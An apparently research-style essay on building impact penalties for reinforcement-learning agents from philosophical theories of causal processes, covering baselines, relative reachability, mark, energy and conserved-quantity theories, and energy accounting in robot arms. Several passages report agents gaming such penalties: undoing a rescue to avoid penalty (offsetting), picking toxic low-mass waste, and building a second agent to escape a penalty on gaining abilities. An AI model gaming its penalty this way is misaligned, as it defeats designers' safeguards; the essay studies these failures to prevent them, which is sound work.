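# Turning Causal-Process Theories into a Measurable Impact Penalty for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

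## What the penalty is meant to measure

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent changes its environment. It is meant to make the agent do its task while disturbing little else. Existing penalties measure change by comparing the actual course of events with a hypothetical one, usually one in which the agent does nothing. A designer could instead start from causal-process theories, a family of philosophical views on which a cause brings about its effect through a continuous physical process, such as a transfer of energy or momentum. It might be possible to detect and measure such a process, but whether the measurement could be used as a penalty depends on what the penalty is for.

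A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, the state $s_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment, meaning everything the agent's actions can change, then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Training therefore doesn't discourage harm that the reward leaves out. If a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot earns the most reward by knocking the vase over.

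### Comparing the world with a baseline

No designer can list every vase in advance. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general charge for "change to the environment", which would leave the agent free to act but make it prefer the less disruptive way of reaching its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

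$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, with which the designer compares the actual state $s$. The function $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and the weight $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. With a sensible $\beta$, the robot walks around the vase because the detour takes only a little time, but a robot told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs because it cannot earn the reward otherwise. The weight also has to convert units, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. That matters here because there is no natural way to convert a penalty in joules or bits into units of reward.

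The baseline has to be chosen carefully. If it is the state in which the agent started, the agent is penalized for every departure from that state, including changes it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to stop people and natural processes from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy version of this problem, a sushi restaurant on a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it.

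The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, where "doing nothing" means taking a "noop" action, equivalent to switching the agent off for one step. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline creates a new problem when the task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, which they call offsetting.

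The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. This baseline branches off one step ago instead of at the start, so the agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it afterwards. Some effects arrive late. For example, a vase placed on a conveyor belt breaks only when it reaches the end. The calculation therefore runs both the actual state and the baseline forward under inaction and compares the two continuations.

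There remains the deviation $d$. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, takes the agent's impact to be the loss of places it could still get to. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$, shrinks with the number of steps that the best route needs, and is 0 if no route exists. Then

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\big),$$

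where $N$ is the number of possible states and the sum runs over every one of them. In words, one asks of every state how much harder it is to reach from where things are than from the baseline, ignores the states that have become easier to reach, and averages.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with this penalty for 10,000 episodes each, chose the best $\beta$ for each case, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In their third grid, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and can either push it somewhere recoverable or wedge it permanently in a corner. The table shows the outcomes for the version of relative reachability that counts the steps a route takes.

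| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Agent removes the dish | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Safe | Agent puts the vase back | Safe |
| Box | Safe | Safe | Safe |

These are good results, but the problems were very small, and the experimenters gave the agent a perfect model of the environment to predict what the empty action would have led to. They also computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is not tractable beyond such small grids.

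Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent that stops driving a car on a highway will probably crash it. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

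### Dependence and production

The coffee case has a structure that philosophers of causation know well. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* illustrates it with two expert stone-throwers, Suzy and Billy, who both aim at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her stone arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's stone, equally well aimed, would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the breaking and Billy's did not, yet the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown.

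Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which holds when the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, which holds when the cause brings the effect about through a connected chain of events. The two usually occur together, but in the bottle case Suzy's throw produces the breaking although the breaking does not depend on it. The exact time and manner of the breaking may still depend on her throw, so Hall uses an example from Stephen Yablo that removes this dependence too. In it, Billy's stone carries sensors, an engine and instructions to ensure that the bottle breaks exactly when and how it does. The stone never has to intervene, so Suzy's throw still breaks the bottle, even though the breaking would have been exactly the same without it.

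If a learning agent takes Suzy's place and the penalty uses the inaction baseline, the bottle is broken in both the actual and the imagined course of events from the moment Billy's stone would have landed, and it adds nothing to the penalty after that. Existing penalties thus measure dependence, and they leave the agent free to damage anything it predicts will be lost anyway. This is not obviously a mistake, since restraint would not save the bottle. But the prediction may be wrong (Billy may miss), and a designer may reasonably want an agent that stays cautious even when it forecasts damage.

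Hall ties production to three theses. Transitivity is the thesis that if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$. Locality is the thesis that an unbroken series of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, links every cause to its effect. Intrinsicness is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with what a process is like in itself, settle its causal structure, whatever else is going on nearby. Hall shows that dependence does not in general satisfy any of the three, and he assigns omissions and preventions to dependence alone. He treats the grouping of the three theses as a working hypothesis, because he has only a hunch that they belong together.

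Causal-process theories appeal to a designer mostly because they treat causation as intrinsic to the process. On these theories, Suzy's throw is a cause because of what her stone did on its way to the bottle, so Billy and anything else that might have happened are irrelevant. A designer could trace the chain outwards from the agent's action, in a sensor record or a simulator's log, and add up what passed along it. The penalty would need no baseline, so it would avoid the need for a perfect model and the problems of offsetting and the crashing car.

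There are early reasons to doubt this hope. Hall's analysis of production, which he calls speculative, starts from sets of events that suffice for the effect, meaning that the effect follows from the laws if these events and no others occur at that time. But other events nearly always do occur, so the test depends on what would have happened without them. It therefore still relies on an imagined alternative, now with Billy removed instead of Suzy, and Hall concedes that one might well call his analysis counterfactual.

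Something similar happens in a recent attempt to define an agent's influence in physical terms. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines a "causal footprint" from conserved quantities and their flow across the agent's boundary. The purpose is to measure intelligence, not to restrain it. Fagan adds up the irreversible dissipation in the region that the agent can affect, and then subtracts the dissipation that the same region would have shown with a passive agent:

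$$W_{\text{causal}} = W_{\text{enabled}}^{\text{actual}} - W_{\text{enabled}}^{\text{default}}.$$

Subtracting the default outcome keeps the penalty from attributing to the agent changes that would happen anyway, such as hot things cooling and raised things falling. A causal-process theorist can reply that following each process separately could also keep the agent's effects distinct from the background, but this requires a definition of a causal process precise enough to compute with.

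### What designers have trained so far

Five searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no agent trained on a penalty that its designers explicitly derived from a process theory of causation. These searches are too few to show that none exists, especially since an engineer might build one under another name.

The closest existing work to this penalty is *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022), which trains an agent on a version of the two stone-throwers. A camper can light a fire at a safe site for a reward of 10, or at an unsafe but easier site for a reward of 20. The unsafe fire burns down the forest, which gives a reward of −100, but a pyromaniac will burn it down in any case. The totals are −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, so an ordinary agent learns to camp unsafely. Herlau instead penalizes the agent for the fire only if its own action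 was an actual cause of it, in proportion to how much the agent hastened that cause. The agent trained this way avoids causing the fire.

Production theories of causation would support that verdict, but Herlau reaches it differently. Under the definition used, an action is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome with some other circumstances held at suitable values, here with the pyromaniac idle. Applying this definition requires considering more imagined alternatives than using a baseline does, and the designer also has to supply the causal diagram.

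Other papers still compare an agent's actions with inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline, partly so that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. For software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if, compared with an empty action, it changes the probabilities for designated outside systems, such as ledgers and databases, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change.

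### What a usable measure must do

To replace these comparisons, a production measure must be computable from the available observations, attribute changes to the agent that made them, and come in degrees. It must also be hard to lower without reducing the real impact.

The observations are a camera image, joint sensor readings or a program's log, never the full physical state, and even the full state would not help much. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) notes that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, which then rearrange others, so lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather and, through it, who is born. This difficulty remains even without the comparison that Naiff and Goel consider essential to low impact. The chain from finger to weather is continuous and physical, and by transitivity the finger is a cause of everything at the end of it, so a production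 measure needs a principled point at which to stop counting effects.

It is hard to decide which changes the agent caused, because loose tests attribute nearly all of them to it. *Did I do that?* (2021) examines a test that counts an action as having an effect if some other action would have led to a different result. By this test, an agent standing next to a box affects the box even when it leaves it alone, because it could have pushed it, and almost every action in every state counts as having an effect. A test based on causal production should do better here, because an agent that doesn't touch the box transmits no force to it.

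Production is a yes-or-no relation, so it can't by itself measure how large an impact is. Hall means it to be egalitarian, so that the big bang is as much a cause of today's snowfall as the cold front is. The amount has to come from whatever the process carries. A poor scale does harm, as Krakovna and colleagues found with a simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, and it failed the box test with every baseline. Relative reachability does better, but its penalty also levels off. If step counts are ignored and every combination of broken and intact vases is equally represented among the states, the first broken vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. A physical quantity such as energy would not level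 off in this way, but it may track the wrong thing. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, this would be a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

The last requirement is that the measure still work once an agent is trained against it, because the agent will find any gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller picks the reaction with the least waste, which may be the one whose waste is mostly toxic. Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalized for gaining abilities can avoid the penalty by building a second agent, whose abilities the penalty does not cover. A measure that respected transitivity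 would in principle penalize the first agent for what the second one does, provided that someone can trace the causal chain that far. If the measure covers only energy, an agent can also cause damage by sending a message, since a message carries very little energy.

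## Choosing a theory of causal processes to implement

Philosophers who explain causation through processes disagree about what a process carries from cause to effect. Their candidates include marks, energy, momentum, other conserved quantities and information. The choice determines what a designer has to record to compute the penalty, and some of these quantities exist in a physics simulator but not in a database.

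Whatever the quantity, the theory has to separate causal processes from pseudo-processes such as shadows, which look like moving objects but carry nothing along. Hans Reichenbach's classic example, which Kistler explains in *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025), is a fast rotating projector that throws a spot of light onto a distant wall. If the wall is far enough away, the spot crosses it faster than light. This breaks no law of physics, because the projector produces each position of the spot separately and no position influences the next one.

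Bertrand Russell's 1948 account does not make this distinction. Russell called a series of events a causal line if some of them allow inferences about the others, regardless of what happens elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, spots and shadows allow such inferences just as solid objects do. An engineer could easily repeat Russell's mistake, because software that tracks objects in camera images follows anything that persists and changes smoothly. A robot with a penalty based on such a tracker would lose reward for moving its own shadow.

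Three cases will serve as tests: a moving shadow, a spot of light that someone marks with a red filter, and a shadow that crosses an electrically charged plate.

### Marks

Wesley Salmon's theory of 1984 identifies causal processes by their ability to transmit a mark, meaning a local change in structure. A scratch on a billiard ball travels with the ball, so the rolling ball is a causal process. The exact definition concerns a process $P$ that would keep a characteristic $Q$ unchanged between two points $A$ and $B$ of its history if nothing interacted with it. Suppose a single local interaction at $A$ changes $Q$ into $Q^*$. Then $P$ transmits this mark to $B$ if and only if it shows $Q^*$ at $B$ and at every stage in between, without additional interactions. (Salmon wrote only "if", but the principle cannot exclude anything without "only if".)

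Salmon defines a causal interaction similarly. Two processes meet at a point $S$, and each has a characteristic that it would have kept on both sides of $S$ if they had not met. The meeting is a causal interaction if both characteristics change there and both changes last for some interval afterwards.

An engineer can't determine an ability from a log of what happened, so applying the theory literally means altering each object, shielding it from other influences and checking whether the alteration persists. This is feasible in a simulator, where the engineer can save the state, paint an object red and run the simulation forward, but it isn't feasible in a real kitchen.

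If someone holds a red filter close to the wall, the spot turns red as it passes and then white again, so it transmits no mark and the definition correctly excludes it. If the person runs alongside the spot with the filter, the spot stays red, and the definition excludes it only because of the words "without additional interactions". But those words also exclude real causal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a falling body moves under a field and a sound wave can't exist without a medium, so neither would remain uniform in the absence of interactions.

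Shadows are a further problem for Salmon's theory. Philip Kitcher imagined a passenger holding a flag out of a moving car, which adds a flag to the car's shadow. Salmon's demand for a single local interaction should rule this case out, since the change began at the car, but the shadow also meets the altered pattern of sunlight locally, on the wall. Salmon also did not restrict what may count as a characteristic. In the morning, the edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. Later in the day it is not, and the shadow then "carries" this change. Kistler adds that the definitions appear to be circular, because a mark is what a causal interaction introduces, and an interaction is causal if it introduces a mark.

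The most damaging objection to using the mark theory in an impact penalty comes from Froeyman, who argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that it is really a theory of dependence. According to Froeyman, Salmon calls some processes causal only because they can take part in causal interactions, and the ability to carry a mark is just a test by which observers recognize them. The theory therefore rests on its definition of interaction, which depends on what each process would have done if the two had not met. When two billiard balls collide, for example, the collision is causal because the balls would otherwise have rolled on as before. This makes the mark theory a counterfactual theory that calls causes "interactions". Salmon himself eventually gave up the mark theory because it relied on counterfactuals.

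A designer who adopts the mark theory therefore still needs a baseline, though a much smaller one than the inaction baseline. It covers only how one object would have continued, for a short time, without one encounter. This is enough in the ordinary case of Suzy and Billy. Without Suzy's stone, the bottle would have stayed whole for a moment longer, until Billy's stone arrived, so her stone's impact is a causal interaction. But the mark theory fails in Yablo's version, the case that separates production most sharply from dependence. There, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle at the same instant and in the same way. The bottle would not have stayed whole any longer without Suzy's stone, so her stone's impact does not meet the definition of a causal interaction.

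### Transfers of energy and momentum

Jerrold Aronson proposed in 1971 that a cause transfers a quantity, such as momentum, kinetic energy or heat, to the object it affects. On this theory, an effect is an "unnatural" change in an object, meaning one that would not come about in the normal course of events without outside interference. The cause is a body in contact with that object when the change occurs. The body has the quantity before the contact, and the quantity then passes to the object and appears as the change.

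Aronson's theory is awkward to use as a penalty for two reasons. First, it requires contact, so all causation is direct, and the designer has to add a rule for chains in which one object pushes another. Second, it distinguishes natural from unnatural changes, which requires a standard of normality. If a robot nudges a vase off a shelf, someone has to decide whether the fall is part of the normal course of events.

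Fair (1979), in *Causation and the flow of energy*, drops the appeal to normality and reduces causation to a transfer of energy or momentum in the physicist's sense. $A$ causes $B$ if and only if physics can redescribe both as objects that carry energy or momentum, or as manifestations of these quantities, and some of the energy or momentum passes from the objects underlying $A$ to those underlying $B$. The amount follows from the rate at which energy or momentum crosses the surface between them. If $\Phi_{A \to B}(t)$ is that rate, the total transfer between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ is

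$$T_{A \to B} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \Phi_{A \to B}(t)\, dt.$$

The amount of a conserved quantity, such as energy, transferred between objects comes in degrees. To measure it, an engineer must draw a boundary around every object and record what crosses it, which is reasonable to expect with a simulator or a robot that has force sensors. Following a particular portion of energy through several bodies is harder, because conservation laws do not determine which portion is which once many bodies interact.

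Fair's theory handles the test cases easily. No energy passes from one position of a shadow to the next. The spot's energy travels from the projector to the wall and never along the wall, whatever colour the filter gives the spot. The plate's charge is irrelevant because Fair counts only energy and momentum. The drawback is that everyday causes and effects must be redescribed in those terms, and a designer who wants to penalize "annoying the customer" needs that redescription now. Fair does not claim to explain in detail how John's anger caused him to hit Bill, and leaves a full account to a future unified science.

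### Conserved quantities

Phil Dowe widened the list from energy and momentum to any conserved quantity, including electric charge. His theory defines a causal process as "a world line of an object which possesses a conserved quantity" and a causal interaction as a crossing of world lines (paths of objects through space and time) at which the objects exchange such a quantity. An exchange occurs when the amount of the quantity changes in at least one incoming and at least one outgoing process, in accordance with the conservation law.

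Here, an object "possesses" a quantity if physics ascribes that quantity to that kind of object, even if the amount is zero. Hausman (2002) explains that an uncharged glass rod possesses charge, with a net amount of zero, whereas a beam of light possesses no amount of charge, not even zero. Shadows have shape, speed and position, but physics ascribes no energy or momentum to them.

*The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising* (Dowe, 1999) is most useful to a designer for its account of how particular causes connect to particular effects. A cause and an effect are linked if a continuous thread of facts runs between them, each of the form $q(a) = x$, meaning that object $a$ has amount $x$ of quantity $q$. Wherever the thread passes to a different object or quantity, there must be an interaction in which the relevant amounts change, and if several quantities change in that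 interaction, a single law must govern the changes. When ball $a$ strikes ball $b$, the thread runs from the momentum $q(a)$ before the collision, through the paired changes $\Delta q(a)$ and $\Delta q(b)$, to the momentum $q(b)$ afterwards.

Dowe's theory translates almost directly into a log. At every time step, the engineer records how much of each quantity every object has, and at every contact, how much each amount changes. The log doesn't show the direction of causation, because exchanges are symmetric. When a bat hits a ball, for example, each changes the other's momentum. Dowe needs a separate theory to tell causes from effects, but a designer can use the time stamp of the agent's action. A thread of processes and interactions connecting two facts also doesn't guarantee that one is causally relevant to the other, and this problem comes up again when the penalty is applied to hard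 cases.

Froeyman argues that Dowe's theory also collapses, this time into Fair's. The argument is that objects possess and exchange the quantities, so talk of world lines adds only that objects can move, and can be dropped by Occam's razor. This is convenient for an engineer, because much the same log serves both theories, with extra columns for charge and any other quantity that Dowe allows.

Salmon adopted conserved quantities too, but with a stricter condition. In the 1997 version, an object's world line counts as a causal process if the object transmits a nonzero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment of its existence. A process transmits the quantity between $A$ and $B$ if and only if it possesses a fixed amount of it at $A$, at $B$ and at every stage in between, with no interaction between $A$ and $B$ that exchanges the quantity. The engineer must now check for exchanges as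 well as for a constant amount, since equal gains and losses could cancel out.

Salmon's condition for transmitting energy, that the amount stay fixed, is too strict for most of what a robot does. A box sliding across a floor continuously loses energy to the floor, so it possesses energy in Dowe's sense but never transmits it in Salmon's. The box could still qualify as a causal process through another quantity that stays fixed, but that would not help a penalty measured in joules.

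Salmon can say that the spot of light transmits no energy, even though each lit patch of wall receives some, because the spot consists of an unbroken string of fresh interactions between light and wall. Dowe attributes the energy to the patches of wall rather than to the spot. Both replies apply equally to a spot that has passed through a red filter.

Christopher Hitchcock's charged plate is a harder case. A shadow of constant size moves across a plate with a uniform electric charge, so the region in shadow always contains the same amount of charge. The shadow therefore appears to possess a fixed amount of a conserved quantity. Salmon and Dowe both reply that the plate has the charge and the shadow only moves across it. But one can also define an object that consists, at each moment, of whichever piece of the plate is in shadow, and that object does contain charge.

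Dowe denies that the shaded patch is an object, because it is made of different things at different times. Salmon instead adds a rule that where processes intersect, the amount of the quantity in the region must equal the sum of what each process brings. If the shaded patch carried charge, the charge in any region would rise as the shadow passed over it, and it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi then found a counterexample to Salmon's version, in which the right half of the plate has twice the charge density of the left. As the shadow crosses the middle, the charge of the shaded patch doubles, so the patch seems to undergo an exchange even though only a shadow has moved.

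Dowe's answer is better for engineering, because a simulator has a list of bodies that includes neither the shadow nor the shaded patch. But a robot with a camera has no such list and has to rely on its vision system to identify objects. Dowe's theory doesn't help with this, since it assumes that the identity of objects over time is already given.

There is also a danger of counting too many events as causally connected. Kistler notes that some physical transmission, such as an exchange of photons, often links events that are close together. One can reply by selecting only the processes that lead to the effect in question. This works for a scientist explaining why Peter stood up, but less well for an impact penalty, which must cover effects that nobody listed beforehand. Weighting each exchange by its energy helps somewhat, because the light reflecting off a robot carries little energy.

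### Which quantities count as conserved

Both versions of the theory face a charge of circularity. They define causal interaction in terms of conserved quantities, and a quantity is conserved if its total amount in a closed system stays constant. Hitchcock objected that a closed system is one that has no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, the definition of causal interaction relies on causal interaction itself.

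Dowe suggested that a system is closed with respect to energy when there is no net flow of energy into or out of it. Choi (2003), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems*, finds this circular too, because the word "flow" already implies conservation. Physicists speak of a flow of energy or charge but never of a flow of speed. Choi also shows that Hitchcock's definition is too crude. A freely falling body exchanges momentum with the gravitational field but keeps the same total energy, so it is closed with respect to energy and open with respect to momentum.

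Choi's own definition compares only amounts. Let $Q_{\text{in}}$ be the amount of a quantity inside the system and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the amount in the rest of the world. The system is closed with respect to $Q$ at time $t$ if and only if

$$\frac{dQ_{\text{in}}}{dt} = \frac{dQ_{\text{out}}}{dt} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{dQ_{\text{in}}}{dt} \neq -\frac{dQ_{\text{out}}}{dt}.$$

It is easier to see what this excludes. A system fails to be closed exactly when

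$$\frac{dQ_{\text{in}}}{dt} = -\frac{dQ_{\text{out}}}{dt} \neq 0,$$

that is, when a gain inside matches a loss outside, or the reverse. An object that slides with friction loses exactly as much energy as the molecules of the surface gain, so it is not closed with respect to energy. For a quantity with a direction, such as momentum, every component has to pass the test.

Under Choi's definition, a system counts as closed with respect to a quantity even when its amount of that quantity changes without a matching change outside. This may seem odd, but Choi needs it to show that some quantities are not conserved. When two electrically neutral particles of unequal mass attract each other by gravity, the lighter one gains speed faster, so its change in velocity has no equal and opposite counterpart. The lighter particle is therefore closed with respect to velocity, yet its velocity changes, so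 velocity is not conserved.

The definition is not circular, because it never mentions causes. But it requires the total amount of the quantity in the rest of the world, which a simulator can add up but a robot in a kitchen can't. A designer who only wants a penalty doesn't need to define causation from scratch, and can take a list of conserved quantities from physics. Choi's comparison is still useful for checking the log, because a loss without a matching gain shows that the log is missing something. It also helps explain when small exchanges can be ignored. Physicists treat a heavy body falling through air as approximately closed, because it exchanges little energy with the air compared with what it has, but they don't treat a feather that way.

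If we can choose the quantities freely, shadows again count as causal processes. John Norton warned in 2007 that anyone who is permissive here could construct artificial conserved quantities to make any chosen process causal. For example, we could assign 1 to a particular shadow and 0 to the rest of the world, then reassign the 1 to the rest of the world when the shadow disappears. The total is always 1, so the shadow possesses a conserved quantity and Choi's definition does not exclude it.

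In the physical world, a designer can avoid this problem by using only quantities that physics recognizes, but that does not work in toy environments. In a grid where boxes move but never disappear, the number of boxes is conserved and the number of intact vases is not, so a penalty based on conserved quantities would measure only the boxes. Which quantities are conserved depends on the laws. On Choi's analysis, even force is conserved in classical mechanics without electromagnetism. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2024) defends the view that metaphysical study adds nothing factual to the connections that science has discovered, but a designer can accept this view and still measure those connections.

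### Information and triggers

Physical quantities leave out much of what agents do. In Salmon's own example of a remote-controlled garage door, a finger presses a button, a radio signal travels to the motor, and the motor lifts the door. Almost none of the energy that lifts the door comes from the finger.

Krajewski (1997), in *Energetic, informational, and triggering causes*, distinguishes three main kinds of causal connection: the transfer of energy, the transfer of information, and the triggering of a transfer of energy, information or both. On this division, the finger transfers a little energy to the button, the radio signal transfers information to the receiver, and the signal's arrival triggers the flow of electrical energy into the motor. A penalty based on this division needs a separate entry for each kind. For a trigger, the engineer must record how much stored energy was released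 and which event released it. Identifying that event is itself a causal judgement, and measuring energy is not enough to make it.

John Collier tried to explain all causation in terms of information. In his 1999 theory, causation occurs when "a particular token of a quantity of information" passes between two states of a system. Illari (2010) explains the theory in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*. To find the information in an object, one asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions that identify it uniquely, writes the answers as a string of ones and zeros, and compresses the string. The equivalent compressed descriptions form a mathematical space whose dimension is the amount of information. A process $P$ in a system is causal from $t_0$ to $t_1$ if and only if some particular part of the system's information involved in the stages of $P$ is identical at both times.

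Because Collier's theory concerns tokens of information, implementing it requires a record of where each piece of information came from. Russell described two clouds of the same glowing gas that emit the same spectral lines although neither affects the other. They contain the same information, as two copies of a newspaper do, but no particular piece of it has passed between them. An engineer who records only that two signals match would wrongly treat the clouds as causally connected.

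The same problem arises with the shadow. It keeps its outline as it crosses the wall, so the outlines at two times match perfectly. But the later outline gets its shape from the car and the sunlight, not from the earlier outline. A red filter at the projector would likewise give every later spot the same colour without any spot passing it to the next. And a shadow that crosses a charged plate carries away no information about the charge. The theory therefore gives the right verdicts, but only if we can already trace how the information travelled.

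Collier's 2010 version describes that route as a channel. A channel connects the parts of a system by rules that let us infer something about one part's state from another's, as in a torch, where the switch, battery, case and bulb are connected. For a physical causal process, the channel must preserve part of the information through every intermediate state, and the process must also obey a principle that ties information to physical entropy. Inference alone is again too weak a test, because anyone who knows the car's speed can infer the next position of its shadow from the present one. Russell's causal lines had the same problem.

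### Mechanisms and the reach of physics

Another approach tracks the interacting parts of a system rather than a single quantity. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. In his theory, two events are causally related if and only if a mechanism connects them. To implement this, an engineer would record the parts and the interactions that actually took place among them.

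Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver emphasize activities, such as pushing, binding and breaking, which join the stages of a mechanism into a continuous whole. They accept that Salmon's analysis may fully describe some interactions in fundamental physics, but object that marks and conserved quantities leave out much of what scientists in other fields know about how one thing produces another. A log based on this theory would record activities as well as objects, for example that the arm pushed the cup and the cup broke.

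Shadows and spots are no problem for such a log, because a shadow in one position does not act on the shadow in the next. The mechanism runs from the light source to each position separately, with or without a filter, and the charge on the plate plays no part in it. The weakness is in explaining what an interaction is. Glennan explains interactions through laws or similar relations, and Illari objects that these are familiar tools from existing theories, mostly those based on dependence. If "pushing" and "breaking" are instead basic and have nothing in common, a penalty has no common scale for adding them up, and the designer would have to choose a weight for every verb.

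Illari mainly argues that an account of production must apply well beyond physics. Researchers who study whether smoking causes cancer don't measure charge or momentum, and a ceremony marries two people because of the country's laws, regardless of the energy involved. Yet these fields need the idea of a link between cause and effect. Biochemists reject a proposed reaction if it requires more energy than the cell has available, and nobody accepts a cause whose influence would have had to travel faster than light. Theories of dependence don't explain such reasoning, because they relate a cause to its effect without describing anything in between.

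Illari therefore separates a complete theory of causation from an account of production alone, which explains which links are possible. The narrower account can leave context and causal relevance to theories of dependence, but it must still apply across the sciences and handle absences, such as a missed phone call, a problem that comes up again later for the penalty. Illari proposes treating production as the transmission of information through mechanisms, with each science discovering which forms of transmission exist in its field.

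The argument is strong as a criticism of penalties measured only in joules. An agent that deletes a customer's records does something serious that can't be usefully described in terms of momentum. The argument is weaker as a positive proposal. Illari concedes that the account would lose its unity if there turn out to be several notions of information. Even if a database and a chemical signal both contain bits, a designer shouldn't necessarily penalize them equally.

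No single theory suits every environment. Dowe's is the most practical for robots and physics simulators, with energy and momentum as the quantities to track and a fixed list of objects to exclude shadows. Software and grid worlds require tracking information, or actual marks that a program attaches and passes on. These marks avoid part of Froeyman's objection, because the program records which objects received them, not just which could have. Triggers require records of both the physical quantities and the information or marks.

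| Theory | Quantity to record | Environments where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon's mark transmission | Whether a change made to an object persists | Simulators and software that allow test changes; rarely practical elsewhere |
| Aronson's and Fair's transfer | Energy or momentum that passes between objects | Physical settings and physics simulators |
| Dowe's conserved quantities | Amount of energy, momentum or charge in each object, and its change at each contact | Physical settings and physics simulators with a list of objects |
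| Salmon's 1997 transmission | A fixed, nonzero amount, and the absence of exchanges on the way | The same, but only for stretches without exchange of that quantity |
| Krajewski's three kinds | Energy, information, and stored energy or information released by a trigger | Energy in physical settings; information also in software; triggers in both |
| Collier's token of information | A particular piece of information and its route | Any environment with distinguishable states, if someone can trace the route |
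| Mechanisms | Parts, and the activities that connect them | Any environment with known working parts, but without a common unit |

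## Measuring energy and momentum transfer in robots and simulators

A physics simulator can supply nearly all of the energy and momentum data that Dowe's theory requires, and force sensors on a robot can supply part of it. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to say how much of the energy each agent transferred when several push the same object, and whether transferring more energy means more impact.

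In this example, a robot arm pushes a 2 kg vase slowly and steadily 0.3 m across a table. The friction coefficient is 0.4, so friction resists the push with a force of 0.4 times the vase's weight.

### From contact forces to joules

The engineer first draws the agent's boundary. For a robot arm, the boundary can follow the outer surface of the links and gripper, so that whatever the gripper holds lies outside. If a held object counted as part of the agent, lifting a vase would incur no penalty.

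The boundary matters because the motors also spend energy on the arm itself. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, write the power balance of a robot as

$$\dot E = \dot q^\top \tau + \dot x^\top F - \dot q^\top D\, \dot q.$$

$E$ is the robot's own mechanical energy, $q$ its joint angles, $\tau$ the motor torques, $x$ the position of the hand, $F$ the force that the surroundings exert on the hand, and $D$ the friction in the joints. A dot marks a rate of change. The first term is the power the motors supply, and the last is the power friction turns into heat. The middle term is the power that enters through the hand, so its negative is the power the robot delivers to its surroundings. An impact penalty must use the middle term, because the motor term can be large even when the arm is moving in empty air and the middle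 term is zero.

Next, the engineer fixes a reference frame, here the floor of the room, and measures all velocities relative to it. At each contact $c$, the engineer multiplies the force $\mathbf F_c$ that the agent exerts by the velocity $\mathbf v_c$ of the touched surface, counting only the part of the force that points along the motion. Adding this up over time and over all contacts gives the energy transferred:

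$$W = \sum_c \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \mathbf F_c(t) \cdot \mathbf v_c(t)\, dt.$$

Integrating the contact force over time, without multiplying by velocity, gives the momentum transferred. If the gripper slips along an object, the two surfaces move at different velocities, and the arm loses more energy than the object gains. The difference heats the contact, so the log should include both velocities. If the gripper twists the object, the energy integral also needs a term for torque times angular velocity.

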